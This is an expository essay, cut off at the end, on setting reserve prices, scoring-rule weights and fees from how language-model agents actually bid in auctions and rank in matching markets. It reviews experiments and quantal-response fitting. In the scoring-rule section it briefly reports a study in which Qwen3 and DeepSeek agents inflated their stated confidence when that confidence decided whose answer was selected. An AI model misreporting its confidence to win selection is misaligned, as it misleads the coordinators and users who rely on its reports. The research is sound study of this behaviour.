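# Setting reserve prices, scoring rules and fees from the observed behaviour of language-model bidders and reporters

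## What is tuned, and why might standard theory not be enough?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which participants who pursue their own ends still produce the result the rule-maker wants. Together, the rules form a mechanism, which turns participants' bids or reports into allocations (who gets what) and payments. Examples include auctions, schemes that pay forecasters for accuracy, and marketplaces that charge sellers a commission. Most mechanisms contain a few numbers that someone has to choose, and the theory usually derives them by assuming that each participant takes the action that serves it best.

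A language-model agent is a language model, together with its prompt and tools, that bids, reports or sells on someone's behalf. An auction house can observe whether the agent takes the action that serves that person best. The designer therefore has a second way to choose the numbers, by basing them on what the agents do. A number chosen this way is a tuned parameter.

### One seller and three bidders

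Suppose a seller offers a used server to three language-model agents. Each agent has a private value, which is what the server is worth to its own client, regardless of its worth to the others. The seller does not know these values.

The seller might run a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an agent values the item at $60. If the best rival bid is $50, bidding $60 wins and earns a $10 profit, while a cautious bid of $45 loses the auction. If the best rival bid is $70, bidding $75 wins but loses $10. Whatever the others bid, the agent can't do better than bidding $60, so bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. A mechanism is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. *Long-term causal effects of economic mechanisms on agent incentives* (2014) points out that designers like such mechanisms because they can anticipate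 how participants will behave.

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder that bids its full value makes no profit even if it wins. How much less it should bid depends on how far its rivals bid below their own values. The standard theoretical solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each bidder's strategy is the best reply to the others'. If there are three bidders who care only about expected profit, and their values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, each bids two-thirds of its value in equilibrium, so the agent with the $60 value bids $40.

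The third format is the ascending clock. A displayed price rises in small steps, each agent says at every step whether it stays or exits, and the last one left pays the price at which its last rival exited. The clock differs from the second-price auction only in the questions bidders answer. It allocates and charges in the same way, and staying until the price reaches one's value is again a dominant strategy.

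### Three kinds of number

The seller sets a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. In a second-price auction, the reserve works like one more bid. If only one agent bids above a $50 reserve, that agent pays $50. If no agent does, the seller keeps the server. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy because no agent's bid can change the reserve.

The second kind of number is used when a coordinator pays agents to report probabilities, such as the probability that a proposed software fix will work. A scoring rule turns the report and the eventual outcome into a score, and multiplying the score by the score weight, η, gives the reporter's payoff. With η = 10, a score of 0.8 earns the reporter 8 units.

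Fees and penalties are the third kind. Suppose an agent can earn $8 more by leaving a defect out of its listing, and the platform inspects one sale in four. A seller that weighs expected gain against expected loss will disclose the defect once the fine exceeds $32.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Scoring rules need a closer look, because their promise of honesty depends on a condition that is easy to forget. The usual example is the Brier score. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as a reward:

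S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)²

Here r is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let q be what the reporter believes. With probability q it expects to score 1 − (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − q it expects 1 − r². Weighting the two and collecting terms gives

expected score = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The report r affects only the last term, which is zero when r = q and lowers the expected score otherwise. A reporter that believes the probability is 0.6 expects a score of 0.76 if it reports 0.6 and 0.67 if it reports 0.9.

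Some reasonable-looking alternatives fail this test. If the coordinator pays 1 minus the absolute difference between report and outcome, the same reporter expects 0.52 from honestly reporting 0.6 and 0.60 from claiming certainty, so it claims certainty.

The general definition of a proper scoring rule comes from Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A rule is proper if reporting one's actual belief maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. They treat scores as rewards. Much of the later literature reverses the sign, so forecasters minimise a loss, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) warns. A formula copied from one paper can therefore reward the wrong reports when used with another paper's convention.

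Proper scores were meant for people. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) traces the idea to work from the 1950s to the 1970s on rewards that would get human experts to state their judgements as probabilities. It also gives the central argument for proper scores, that a forecaster's stated probability should not depend on the particular reward system.

If that holds, there is no need to tune η for a perfect optimiser with no other stake in its report. Doubling η doubles the payoff from every report, so the best report stays the same. The weight begins to matter when the reporter optimises imperfectly or has another stake in what it reports.

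Standard theory assumes that an agent optimises perfectly and has no stake in its report beyond the score. An error of size d lowers the expected score by η × d², which is very little when d is small. An agent that ignores expected losses below 0.01 can therefore be off by 0.1 at η = 1 and by 0.05 at η = 4. The agent may also have another stake, because coordinators often use reported confidence to decide whose answer to use. A small exaggeration then barely lowers the score and may bring the full benefit of being selected. Zhou and colleagues found that agents running on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models raised their stated confidence when it decided selection, even though neither their evidence nor their reports of their own initial confidence had changed.

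### What the textbook values take for granted

The textbook formula for the reserve price uses the distribution of bidders' values and the seller's own value for the item, so it needs no data on bids. In a second-price auction, the theory assumes that agents bid their values. If they bid less, that assumption is wrong and the seller loses revenue.

Suppose a seller sets a reserve of $50 for a server, and three agents with values of $55, $30 and $20 each bid 90% of their value. The top bid is $49.50, so the server goes unsold even though one client would have paid $50. A reserve of $45 would have sold it. But if the top value had been $80, the winner would have cleared either reserve, and the lower one would have cost the seller $5. Which reserve is better depends on how often each situation arises. To work that out, the seller needs the distribution of bids as well as the distribution of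 values.

Some real agents have underbid. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran second-price auctions with four models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B), and all four bid below value on average.

Penalties depend on a different assumption, that the agent reacts to them. The $32 fine in the example above deters a seller that weighs the expected fine against the gain from hiding the defect. An agent whose prompt tells it to close as many sales as it can might omit the defect at any fine. Another agent, trained to disclose defects regardless, needs no fine, so imposing one would only lead to the agent occasionally being fined by mistake. The textbook fine is wrong for both agents, and raising or lowering it would not help with either.

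There are general reasons to expect such departures. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, accept that developers build these systems by optimisation, and that several experiments find language models choosing as expected-utility maximisers would. But they question what the agents optimise for. A developer trains a model to predict text, then adjusts it with further training, and whoever deploys it may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the task), which other parties generally cannot see. An agent may therefore optimise quite well for something other than its client's profit. Hadfield and Koh also caution that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next, and the same caution applies to a fitted reserve price.

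Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, still model the agent as an optimiser but drop the assumption that the designer knows what it wants or what it can do. On one reading they offer, an AI system's "preferences" are only shorthand for coherent behaviour, and they expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (2024) presents a method that uses only observed actions to test whether behaviour is consistent with utility maximisation and then to improve the mechanism, but it still requires agents to maximise utility.

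So the disagreement is about whether an agent's choices are consistent enough for some utility function to describe them. If they are, and the function is close to profit, the textbook values are fine and tuning adds only estimation error. Some models already seem to meet both conditions. Shah, Zhu and colleagues report in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (September 2026 version) that GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes in sealed-bid auctions with private values. A seller who faced only such bidders would gain little from studying them. Tuning is useful when bidders depart from theory, or when the seller cannot tell whether they do.

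### Simulated people and actual bidders

Experiments with language-model bidders serve two purposes, which are easy to confuse partly because the experiments look the same. In some, the model stands in for a person, because the designer is planning an auction for humans and wants a cheap way to predict how they will bid. In others, the model is the actual bidder, and no human will enter bids. Tuning a parameter to language-model agents serves the second purpose.

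Shah and colleagues use language models to simulate human bidders, and describe markets of AI agents as an adjacent subject. Zhu and colleagues, a team with some of the same people, study how to design markets for those agents. The same bid can be a failure for one purpose and a success for the other. GPT-5-mini makes almost none of the mistakes that people make, so it imitates human bidders poorly but is easy to design for. The size of GPT-4o's errors also matters differently for the two purposes. Shah and colleagues conclude that simulations should not be used to predict how far, or in which direction, humans will depart from theory. This limit does not affect a seller whose customers are GPT-4o agents, because the seller is trying to measure the size and direction of GPT-4o's own errors.

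Using human data to set reserve prices for language-model bidders is no safer. People in second-price experiments mostly err by bidding above their values, but most of the models that Shah and colleagues tested erred by bidding below. A seller who adjusted the reserve for human overbidding would therefore move it in the wrong direction.

### The tuning cycle

Setting a number from behaviour takes five steps. For the seller of the server they would run as follows.

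1. Record behaviour. The seller runs auctions and logs each bid, if possible beside the value behind it.
2. Fit a model. The log shrinks to a few quantities. The crudest model has one, a bid factor a, the constant share of its value that an agent bids.
3. Predict. The seller uses the model to work out what the agents would bid, and what revenue would follow, at reserve prices nobody has tried.
4. Choose the reserve with the best predicted result.
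5. Test it on new auctions that played no part in the fit.

Two richer candidates for the second step come from the study of human players. In quantal response models, players are more likely to choose better actions but do not always choose the best one. In level-k models, each player best-responds to opponents it assumes reason one step less than it does.

The first step is hard because a live auction shows the seller bids but not values, so a low bid may come from an agent that underbids or from a client who does not much want the server. *Long-term causal effects of economic mechanisms on agent incentives* makes the more general point that the designer typically never observes truthfulness. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by assigning the values. A platform could do the same with language models by running its own trial auctions, but its trial agents would lack the private system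 prompts that real clients write.

A seller could also skip the model, try ten reserve prices and keep the best. This works if trials are cheap and conditions stay the same. The fitted model is useful for predicting the effects of prices, rules or groups of bidders that the seller has not tried, but its errors affect every such prediction.

Parts of this cycle predate language models. *Empirical mechanism design* means choosing a mechanism's settings by simulating agents inside it, and the survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes several cases. In one, Jordan and colleagues varied parameters such as the reserve price in a simulated advertising auction among the top programs from a trading competition. For each candidate setting, they solved for equilibrium among the programs' strategies and compared the publisher's revenue. This is tuning on simulated play, but it assumes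 equilibrium instead of modelling how agents behave, so it leaves out agents that fail to find their best reply.

The closest precedent that uses behavioural models has human players. Toulis and Parkes (2015), in *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory*, took data from an older experiment in which forty people each played one of two versions of a five-action game with different payoffs. They fitted a model that combines quantal response with levels of reasoning, modelled how the mix of levels drifts over time, and predicted how a switch of payoffs would change revenue in a held-out final period. Across 25 invented fee schedules, their mean squared error was 0.045, against 0.185 for comparing the two groups in the last observed period and 0.361 for difference-in-differences, a standard method that compares changes over time. The revenue was artificial, since nobody in the original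 experiment paid fees, and they compared two given policies instead of searching for the best one. Still, the study covers recording, fitting, predicting and testing with real choices.

They model time because a higher reserve may raise revenue for a while and then lower it, once bidders adapt or leave for another platform. Any seller faces this risk, but language-model agents may adapt differently. Shah and colleagues let bidders see the results of earlier auctions and found no meaningful learning from one auction to the next. The agents' behaviour could instead change all at once, when a client rewrites a prompt or a provider replaces the model.

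Both auction studies of language-model bidders carry out the first step, but neither uses its data to set a reserve price. No published study appears to have completed all five steps for such bidders, including fitting a behavioural model, choosing a parameter and testing it after a model update.

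## How far do language models' bids and rankings depart from theory?

Laboratory auctions supply the first step of the tuning cycle, the record of behaviour, because the experimenter knows the value behind each bid.

### Second-price bids

Zhu and colleagues put three agents in each second-price auction and gave each a random value in whole dollars from $0 to $49. Each agent wrote a short plan and then bid. Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $0.50 below value on average, Gemini 2.0 Flash $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B $5.30. The average value in this design is $24.50, so GPT-4o underbid by about 13% of the average value and Gemma by about 22%.

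These averages obscure large errors in individual bids. Some bids missed the value by $10 to $20, in auctions where no value exceeded $49. Claude's average shortfall is small largely because it bid too high in some auctions and too low in others, so the errors offset each other. Regardless of direction, its bids missed by about $2 on average, four times its mean shortfall.

The written plans help to explain the large misses. When a plan included a dollar figure, the bid nearly always matched it, so most errors were already in the plan. Across all the sealed second-price runs, including those with altered prompts, agents that planned to bid a little under value bid $1.84 below it on average, while agents whose plans had no value-based rule for the bid were $4.84 below. One Gemini agent with a value of $17 decided that half was a good starting point and bid $8.50. Plans without a value-based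 rule made up 75% of Gemma's plans and 29% of GPT-4o's.

A single bid factor describes GPT-4o's bids poorly. Many of them lie within cents of the model's value, and a minority lie many dollars below it. A factor of 0.87 gets the average roughly right but describes neither group. This matters for setting a reserve price, because a reserve blocks each individual bid that falls below it.

About 40% of the plans were exact copies of another plan from the same model with the same prompt and value, and copied plans came with the same bid. A thousand logged bids may therefore hold much less information than a thousand bids from different people, and a seller who treats them as independent will get estimates that look more precise than they are.

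### The same habit under different payment rules

Most of these agents underbid to keep a profit margin. Their most common plan in the second-price auctions was to bid just below value. This makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so bidding below value doesn't lower the price.

GPT-4o used this plan under different payment rules. Zhu and colleagues also tested it in first-price auctions and in third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. With three bidders, theory prescribes bids of two-thirds of value in the first-price auction, the full value in the second-price auction and twice the value in the third-price auction. GPT-4o bid 0.82, 0.88 and 0.88 of its value, so its bids hardly changed, although in theory they should have tripled from the first-price to the third-price auction.

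This matters more to the seller than the individual dollar errors. Suppose, for illustration, that all three agents bid exactly 0.82 of their value in a first-price auction and 0.88 in a second-price auction, with values spread evenly up to $49 and no reserve. The highest of the three values averages $36.75 and the second-highest $24.50. In theory, both formats bring in $24.50 on average. With these bids, the first-price auction brings in 0.82 × $36.75, or about $30.10, and the second-price auction 0.88 × $24.50, or about $21.60.

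Someone might object that the first-price overbidding is reasonable, since an agent facing aggressive rivals has to bid more to win. In this setting it doesn't. Suppose that each rival bids a constant share of its value, and that the share is at least two-thirds. A bid of b then beats one rival with a probability proportional to b, and both with a probability proportional to b². For an agent with value v,

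expected profit is proportional to (v − b) × b²

which is highest at b = 2v/3, whatever share the rivals bid. An agent that bids 0.82 of its value gives up about 18% of the profit its client could have expected. The second-price error is much cheaper for the client. Bidding 0.88 of value against rivals that do the same costs less than 4% of expected profit, while the seller loses 12% of revenue. Clients have little reason to notice or correct an error of that kind, so a seller shouldn't count on their fixing it.

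### Five models on one scale

Shah and colleagues wanted to compare errors across formats whose correct bids differ, so they divided the average absolute error by the average correct bid:

scaled deviation = 100 × (average of |bid − correct bid|) ÷ (average correct bid)

In the second-price auction, the average correct bid is $24.50, so a scaled deviation of 8.7% means that bids missed the correct amount by about $2.10 on average. In the first-price auction, the average correct bid is $16.33, so a scaled deviation of 27.6% means an average miss of about $4.50.

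They tested five models in seven formats, always with three bidders running on the same model. Two formats were ascending clocks, in which the larger models bid closer to value wherever enough data existed. The other five gave these scaled deviations, in per cent:

| Sealed-bid format | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent private values | 0.1 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 38.2 |
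| Second-price, independent private values | 0.2 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, affiliated private values | 1.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 53.1 |
| First-price, common value | 30.2 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 60.0 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 14.8 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 40.6 | 32.3 |

Affiliated values share a random component, so a bidder with a high value can expect its rivals' values to be high too. In the common-value formats, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. The percentages for these formats use a different scale, and most come from about 30 observations, so they are best compared only with each other.

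The first-price row is the most useful for tuning. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all miss the equilibrium bid by about a quarter, usually by bidding too high. Among bids more than 2% away from it, 86% of GPT-4o's, 98% of Claude's and 90% of Gemini's were too high. When Shah and colleagues varied GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its output is, its first-price deviation stayed between 25% and 28%. The size and direction of the error both look steady enough to fit, at least for these three models.

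The second-price figures are less stable. GPT-4o's deviation was 8.7% at the standard temperature of 0.5, but 14.8% at 0.1 and 12.9% at 1.0. A separate run at 0.5 gave 11.8%. At all three temperatures, 81% to 88% of its erring bids were too low. A seller could therefore rely on GPT-4o to underbid but still be wrong by a factor of 1.7 about how much.

Shah and colleagues put most weight on the ranking of formats. The three larger non-reasoning models deviated further from theory in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do, while the small Llama model did the reverse. They describe the first-price format as harder, but the same ranking could also arise if the models ignored the payment rule. An agent that always bids 85% of its value would deviate from theory by 15% in the second-price format and 27.5% in the first-price format, even though neither is harder for it. The order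 is the same for any constant share above 80% and reverses below that. Llama's two figures are consistent with bidding somewhat over 40% of value in both formats. The ranking can still help a seller choose a format, but it can't be used to calculate a reserve price.

### Claude's two directions

The two studies seem to disagree about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhu and colleagues report that it bid slightly too low in the second-price auction, while Shah and colleagues report that about two-thirds of its incorrect bids were too high.

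The comparison is easier in dollars. In a further set of second-price runs, Shah and colleagues give each model's mean deviation as a fraction of the average correct bid, and multiplying by $24.50 puts the two studies side by side:

| Model | Mean deviation, Zhu and colleagues | Mean deviation, Shah and colleagues (converted) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
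| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$2.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$6.40 |

For three models, the average deviation from the theoretical bid has the same sign and about the same size in both studies. Claude's average deviation shifts by a dollar, which is enough to change its sign. Its average miss, ignoring direction, is about $2 in both studies, so the shift comes from a different balance of overbids and underbids.

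Neither paper explains the difference. Both describe the auction rule in the same words, but Shah and colleagues allowed a plan of 100 words instead of 50 and bids in steps of ten cents instead of one. They also told the bidder that this was its only chance and that it should maximise expected profit, a line missing from the second-price template that Zhu and colleagues print. Nobody varied these details one at a time, so any of them, or sampling noise, could be responsible.

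Other results suggest that Claude does not consistently err in one direction. In a separate, smaller set of runs by Zhu and colleagues, it bid 1.07 times its value in second-price auctions. Shah and colleagues found that 70% of its erroneous bids were too low when values were affiliated. A seller facing Claude 3.5 Haiku would do better to assume a mean error of zero with a spread of a few dollars than to raise or lower the reserve.

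The two teams share some members and prompt templates, so their agreement on the other three models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories would be.

### When nobody knows what the item is worth

Suppose that the server from the earlier example has the same resale price for every buyer, and that each agent can only roughly estimate it. The highest bidder is usually the one whose estimate is most inflated. An agent that doesn't allow for this tends to lose money when it wins, which economists call the winner's curse. The allowance should grow with the number of bidders, because the highest of seven estimates is likely to be further off than the highest of four.

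GPT-4o did not allow enough for the winner's curse. In Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions, the winner lost $2.54 on average with four bidders, $4.40 with five, $5.46 with six and $5.55 with seven. The share of winners who made a profit fell from 24% with four bidders to zero with seven. Winners did better under the second-price rule, gaining $1.30 on average with four bidders and roughly breaking even with five, but they still lost about $2.80 with six or seven.

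Avoiding some of these losses required no subtle inference. In their common-value setting, the prompt told agents that the item was worth between $20 and $29, and each agent's estimate could be off by up to $20 either way. If the seven-bidder auctions used the same limits, winners paid about $30 on average for an item worth at most $29. An agent could have avoided much of the loss by never bidding above the stated maximum.

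The narrow range also makes the percentages in the table's common-value rows hard to interpret. The usual formula for the winner's correction assumes an estimate well away from both ends of the possible range. No estimate meets that condition when the range is $9 wide and the error is up to $20. All five models deviated more under first-price than under second-price rules, but these rows support little beyond that ranking. The dollar losses are more reliable because they need no theoretical benchmark, though they cover only GPT-4o.

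*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports similar behaviour from ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents, which bid against programs that stood in for people. The agents bid below their estimates, but when their estimates were high they didn't bid low enough and suffered the winner's curse. Feedback from past auctions made this less severe. Shah and colleagues saw no such learning when GPT-4o repeated sealed-bid auctions without a common value. Agents may learn more from losing money than from missing a small profit, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for the comparison to show this.

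The same study found that equilibrium bidding may not be the best reply to aggressive language-model agents. The calculation above, where two-thirds of value was the right first-price bid against any such rivals, depended on evenly spread private values. In a common-value auction, a competent bidder may have to adjust its bids to the others' mistakes, so a seller with a mixed group of bidders can't assume textbook play even from the competent ones.

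### Rankings in matching markets

In a matching market, participants submit rankings, and the rules use these instead of prices to assign partners or places. The best-known mechanism is deferred acceptance. Students apply to their first choices, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected students apply to their next choices, and this repeats until there are no more rejections. Being rejected by one school doesn't hurt a student's chances at the next, so ranking schools truthfully is a dominant strategy for students.

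Zhu and colleagues had agents play students in a market with four students and four schools, and told each agent its true preferences and which schools were generally popular. They measured the share of school pairs that the agent ranked in the wrong order. Gemini got 7.6% of pairs wrong, Claude 5.8%, Gemma 2.6% and GPT-4o 1.0%. Each ranking contains six pairs, so Claude got about one pair wrong in every three rankings.

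This order is very different from the one in the auctions, where Claude had the smallest average deviation and GPT-4o one of the largest. Someone who used each model's deviation from theory in a second-price auction as a general score for rationality would have picked the wrong models to trust with a ranking.

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested two newer models, a December 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.2 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents ranked five partners under each of five mechanisms, in markets for jobs, high schools and nursery places. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easiest to find. The prompts explained the procedure but did not name the mechanism or say whether honesty was the best strategy.

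Under deferred acceptance, the agents reported truthfully much more often than people did. In the human experiment used for comparison, 45% to 55% of participants ranked truthfully. An adjusted version of deferred acceptance produces better matches for the applicants but sometimes rewards a lie. Under that version, 65% to 70% of people ranked truthfully, and the agents again did so more often. Hoshino and colleagues had predicted the opposite for the adjusted version, reasoning that more rational agents would find the profitable lies.

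Strategy-proofness did not reliably predict which mechanism would draw the most truthful rankings. Top trading cycles, a strategy-proof mechanism in which participants trade their priorities in loops, did not always draw more truthful reports than the adjusted mechanism, which is not strategy-proof. If everyone is truthful, top trading cycles always produces an efficient match, one in which no applicant could do better without another doing worse. In some of the job-market settings, fewer than half of the 100 trials ended in an efficient match, so at least one agent must have misreported in most of them. Under another strategy-proof mechanism, in which applicants choose in random order, at least 99% of trials were efficient in every setting.

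A matching market has no reserve price to adjust, so its coordinator can use results like these to choose among mechanisms. That choice requires data on agents, because they can report very differently under two mechanisms with the same theoretical guarantee.

### Do stronger models make tuning unnecessary?

The strongest objection to fitting reserve prices, scoring rules or fees to these errors is that they come from old models. Zhu and colleagues chose their four main models because they could follow the task but still made enough mistakes to study. The shortfalls of $0.50 to $5.30 therefore don't show how a typical bidder behaves, and more capable models behave very differently.

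In the private-value auctions of Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini placed all 87 of its first-price bids within 2% of the equilibrium bid and all but one of its 87 second-price bids within 2% of value. It produced no usable bids in the clock auctions because, although it stated the right strategy, it never completed the step-by-step procedure. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report testing GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in second-price auctions with the standard description. The models' bids differed from value by three cents on average. Many of their plans contained a proof that truthful bidding is best, which the older models almost never wrote.

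For a private-value auction among such bidders, the objection is right, and fitting the reserve to their bids would only reproduce the textbook reserve. Claude Sonnet 5 is the newest model in either auction study, and I see no sign in these results that later models will return to underbidding.

It is less clear how far the objection extends beyond that. A seller doesn't choose which models its bidders use, and a client may run a cheap or old one. GPT-5-mini also had scaled deviations of 30% and 15% in the common-value auctions, compared with fractions of a per cent with private values, although the common-value benchmark is doubtful. In the matching experiments, misreports persisted with models much newer than GPT-4o. Hoshino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort set to "none", so a coordinator can't tell from a recent model's name alone whether the agent will work through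 the problem before it answers.

The most worrying result came from a small change of wording. Zhu and colleagues reworded the second-price rule to say that the winner paid a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by anyone else. This removed the words "second-highest" without changing the rule. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid their values, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from zero to $8.70.

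Sonnet 5 had mistaken the auction for a first-price one, correctly derived the equilibrium for that format and bid two-thirds of its value. A third of the average value is about $8.20, so an average error of $8.70 is roughly what we would expect if nearly every bid followed that formula. A seller could see GPT-4o's errors in an ordinary log of its bids. But Sonnet 5 bid its exact value every time under the standard wording, so a seller who had logged only those bids would have had no reason to expect bids of two-thirds of value under the other wording.

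## Does a quantal response model describe their choices?

The second step of the tuning cycle is to fit a model to the agents' behaviour, and quantal response is usually the first model considered. It assumes that the more a mistake would reduce an agent's payoff, the less often the agent makes it.

The standard version is the logit form. If U(a) is the expected payoff from action a, the probability that the agent chooses a is

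P(a) = exp(λ × U(a)) ÷ (sum of exp(λ × U) over all available actions)

Suppose an agent has three options worth $3, $2 and $0, and its precision λ is 1 per dollar. It chooses the best option about 70% of the time, the second about 26% and the worst about 4%. With λ = 0 it picks each a third of the time, and with λ = 5 it picks the best more than 99% of the time. These probabilities depend only on payoff differences, so they stay the same if every option is worth $10 more.

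### Beliefs about the other players

The expected payoff from a bid depends on what the rivals bid, so the formula needs the agent's beliefs about them. In a quantal response equilibrium, those beliefs are correct, and each player responds noisily to the others' actual choice probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities that stays the same when every player applies the logit formula to it. One exists for every λ ≥ 0. Play is uniformly random at λ = 0 and approaches a Nash equilibrium as λ grows.

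A simpler approach is to fix the agent's beliefs in advance. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, assume that the agent expects its opponent to choose each of two actions half the time. An auction seller could instead assume that each bidder's beliefs match its rivals' logged bids. That works for describing past auctions, but a new reserve may change the rivals' bids, and then the seller needs the equilibrium calculation.

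### Estimating λ

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the λ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Suppose an agent chooses 100 times between two actions, one worth $2 more than the other, and picks the better one 80 times. The best-fitting λ is the one that gives the better action a probability of 0.8:

λ = ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ $2 ≈ 0.69 per dollar

This shortcut doesn't work with more actions or varying payoffs, so a computer searches for the λ that maximizes the sum of log-probabilities.

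If the same payoffs are written in cents, the estimate becomes 0.0069, although the behaviour is identical, so λ can't be interpreted without its payoff unit. If the stakes themselves change, so that the better action is worth $20 more instead of $2, the same λ predicts that the agent will almost never choose the worse one. The seller has to test that prediction.

If the agent picks the better action all 100 times, the estimate of λ is infinite. If it picks the better action only ten times, the best fit would need a negative λ, which the model doesn't allow, so the estimate is zero. A λ of zero means that the agent chooses at random, although this agent chose the same action nine times out of ten.

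### λ and sampling temperature

Sampling temperature and λ enter similar formulas but describe different things. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and temperature controls how strongly the choice of token follows those scores. λ describes how strongly the choice of action follows money. The two would be interchangeable if the token scores were proportional to expected payoffs, but nothing guarantees that.

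Sampling temperature can affect the fitted quantal response parameter, λ. In an experiment in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a language model saw the colour of a ball and inferred which of two boxes it came from. The fitted λ was 8.93 at temperature 1 and 13.25 at temperature 0.5, and it went towards infinity at temperature 0. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore raised λ by only about half, whereas λ would have doubled if it were inversely proportional to temperature.

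In auctions, the link between temperature and λ is even weaker, because an agent may write a plan before it bids and temperature affects every word of the plan. GPT-4o's second-price errors were larger at temperature 0.1 than at 0.5. An agent at temperature 0 can repeat the same bad bid. Its bids would then have no random variation, but a quantal response fit would still assign it a low λ, because quantal response can account for bad bids only as noise.

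### What the model predicts in a second-price auction

Take one rival whose bid x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent with value v that bids b wins whenever x is below b, and then earns v − x. Summing over those cases gives

expected payoff = vb − b²/2 = v²/2 − (b − v)²/2

The first term is the same for every bid, so the logit formula reduces to

P(b) is proportional to exp(−λ(b − v)²/2)

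This distribution is a bell curve centred on the agent's value, with a standard deviation of 1/√λ before it is cut off at the lowest and highest permitted bids. When rival bids are spread up to $49, the standard deviation in dollars is √(49/λ), so a λ of 2 per dollar means that bids typically miss the agent's value by about $5.

The model predicts that bids will scatter around the agent's value, with no general underbidding. The limits on bids push low-value agents' bids up and high-value agents' bids down, but these effects cancel when values are evenly spread. If agents may bid above 1, the model predicts some overbidding, because any bid above the rival's maximum earns the same as a bid of 1.

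Most of the older models underbid in auctions with three bidders. Against two rivals who bid their values, an overbid costs slightly more than an equal underbid, so logit bids tend to be too low. Suppose λ = 2 per dollar, and values and bids range from $0 to $49. An agent that values the item at $24.50 then bids about $1.30 too low on average. But agents with values near zero have little room to underbid, and the average shortfall across all values is only about 40 cents, compared with GPT-4o's $3.30. The logit model also puts only about 56% of the $24.50 agent's bids below its value, whereas more than 80% of GPT-4o's incorrect bids were too low.

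The logit curve also has the wrong shape. It has a single hump, while GPT-4o's bids form two groups, one accurate and one far off. A λ large enough to describe the accurate bids makes the big misses nearly impossible, and lowering it enough to allow the misses implies that the accurate bids were mostly chance.

### What would have to be added

Risk aversion doesn't explain overbidding in second-price auctions with private values, because bidding one's value is a dominant strategy however much the bidder dislikes risk. It only makes overbids that lose money somewhat rarer. Risk aversion could explain overbidding in first-price auctions, where a higher bid raises the chance of winning. But risk attitude and λ both change how strongly bids respond to payoffs in those auctions, so data from one format at one level of stakes can't separate them well. The seller would have to vary the stakes or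 also offer the agents choices between safe and risky payments.

A bias term is more direct. It moves the centre of the curve from the value v to another point, such as 0.87 × v. If the seller assigns the values, estimating it takes little data. With a spread of $5, a hundred independent bids are enough to estimate the average shortfall to within about $1 and λ to within about 28%. In a live auction, where values are hidden, the seller can't separate the bias from low values even with unlimited data. The bias term also isn't derived from payoffs, so the model gives no reason to expect the same bias under a different payment rule.

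Neither addition produces two separate groups of bids. The seller needs a mixture of types for that, for example one group that bids close to its value and another that bids well below. A mixture of two types has five parameters: a centre and a spread for each type, and one for their relative shares. The smaller group is harder to measure. If it accounts for 10% of 100 bids, the seller has ten bids from which to estimate its average. With a $5 spread, that leaves an error of about $3 either way, and copied plans make the error larger.

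A quantal response model can also include a lapse rate, the chance that an agent ignores the payoffs altogether on a given occasion. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences, precision and lapses together for three open models from 2026, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. This took 1,400 answers for each combination of model, game and assigned persona, with ten answers to each of 100 scenarios and one answer to each of 400 more. The repeats were needed to measure how much an agent's answers to the same scenario vary.

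### Fits in matrix games

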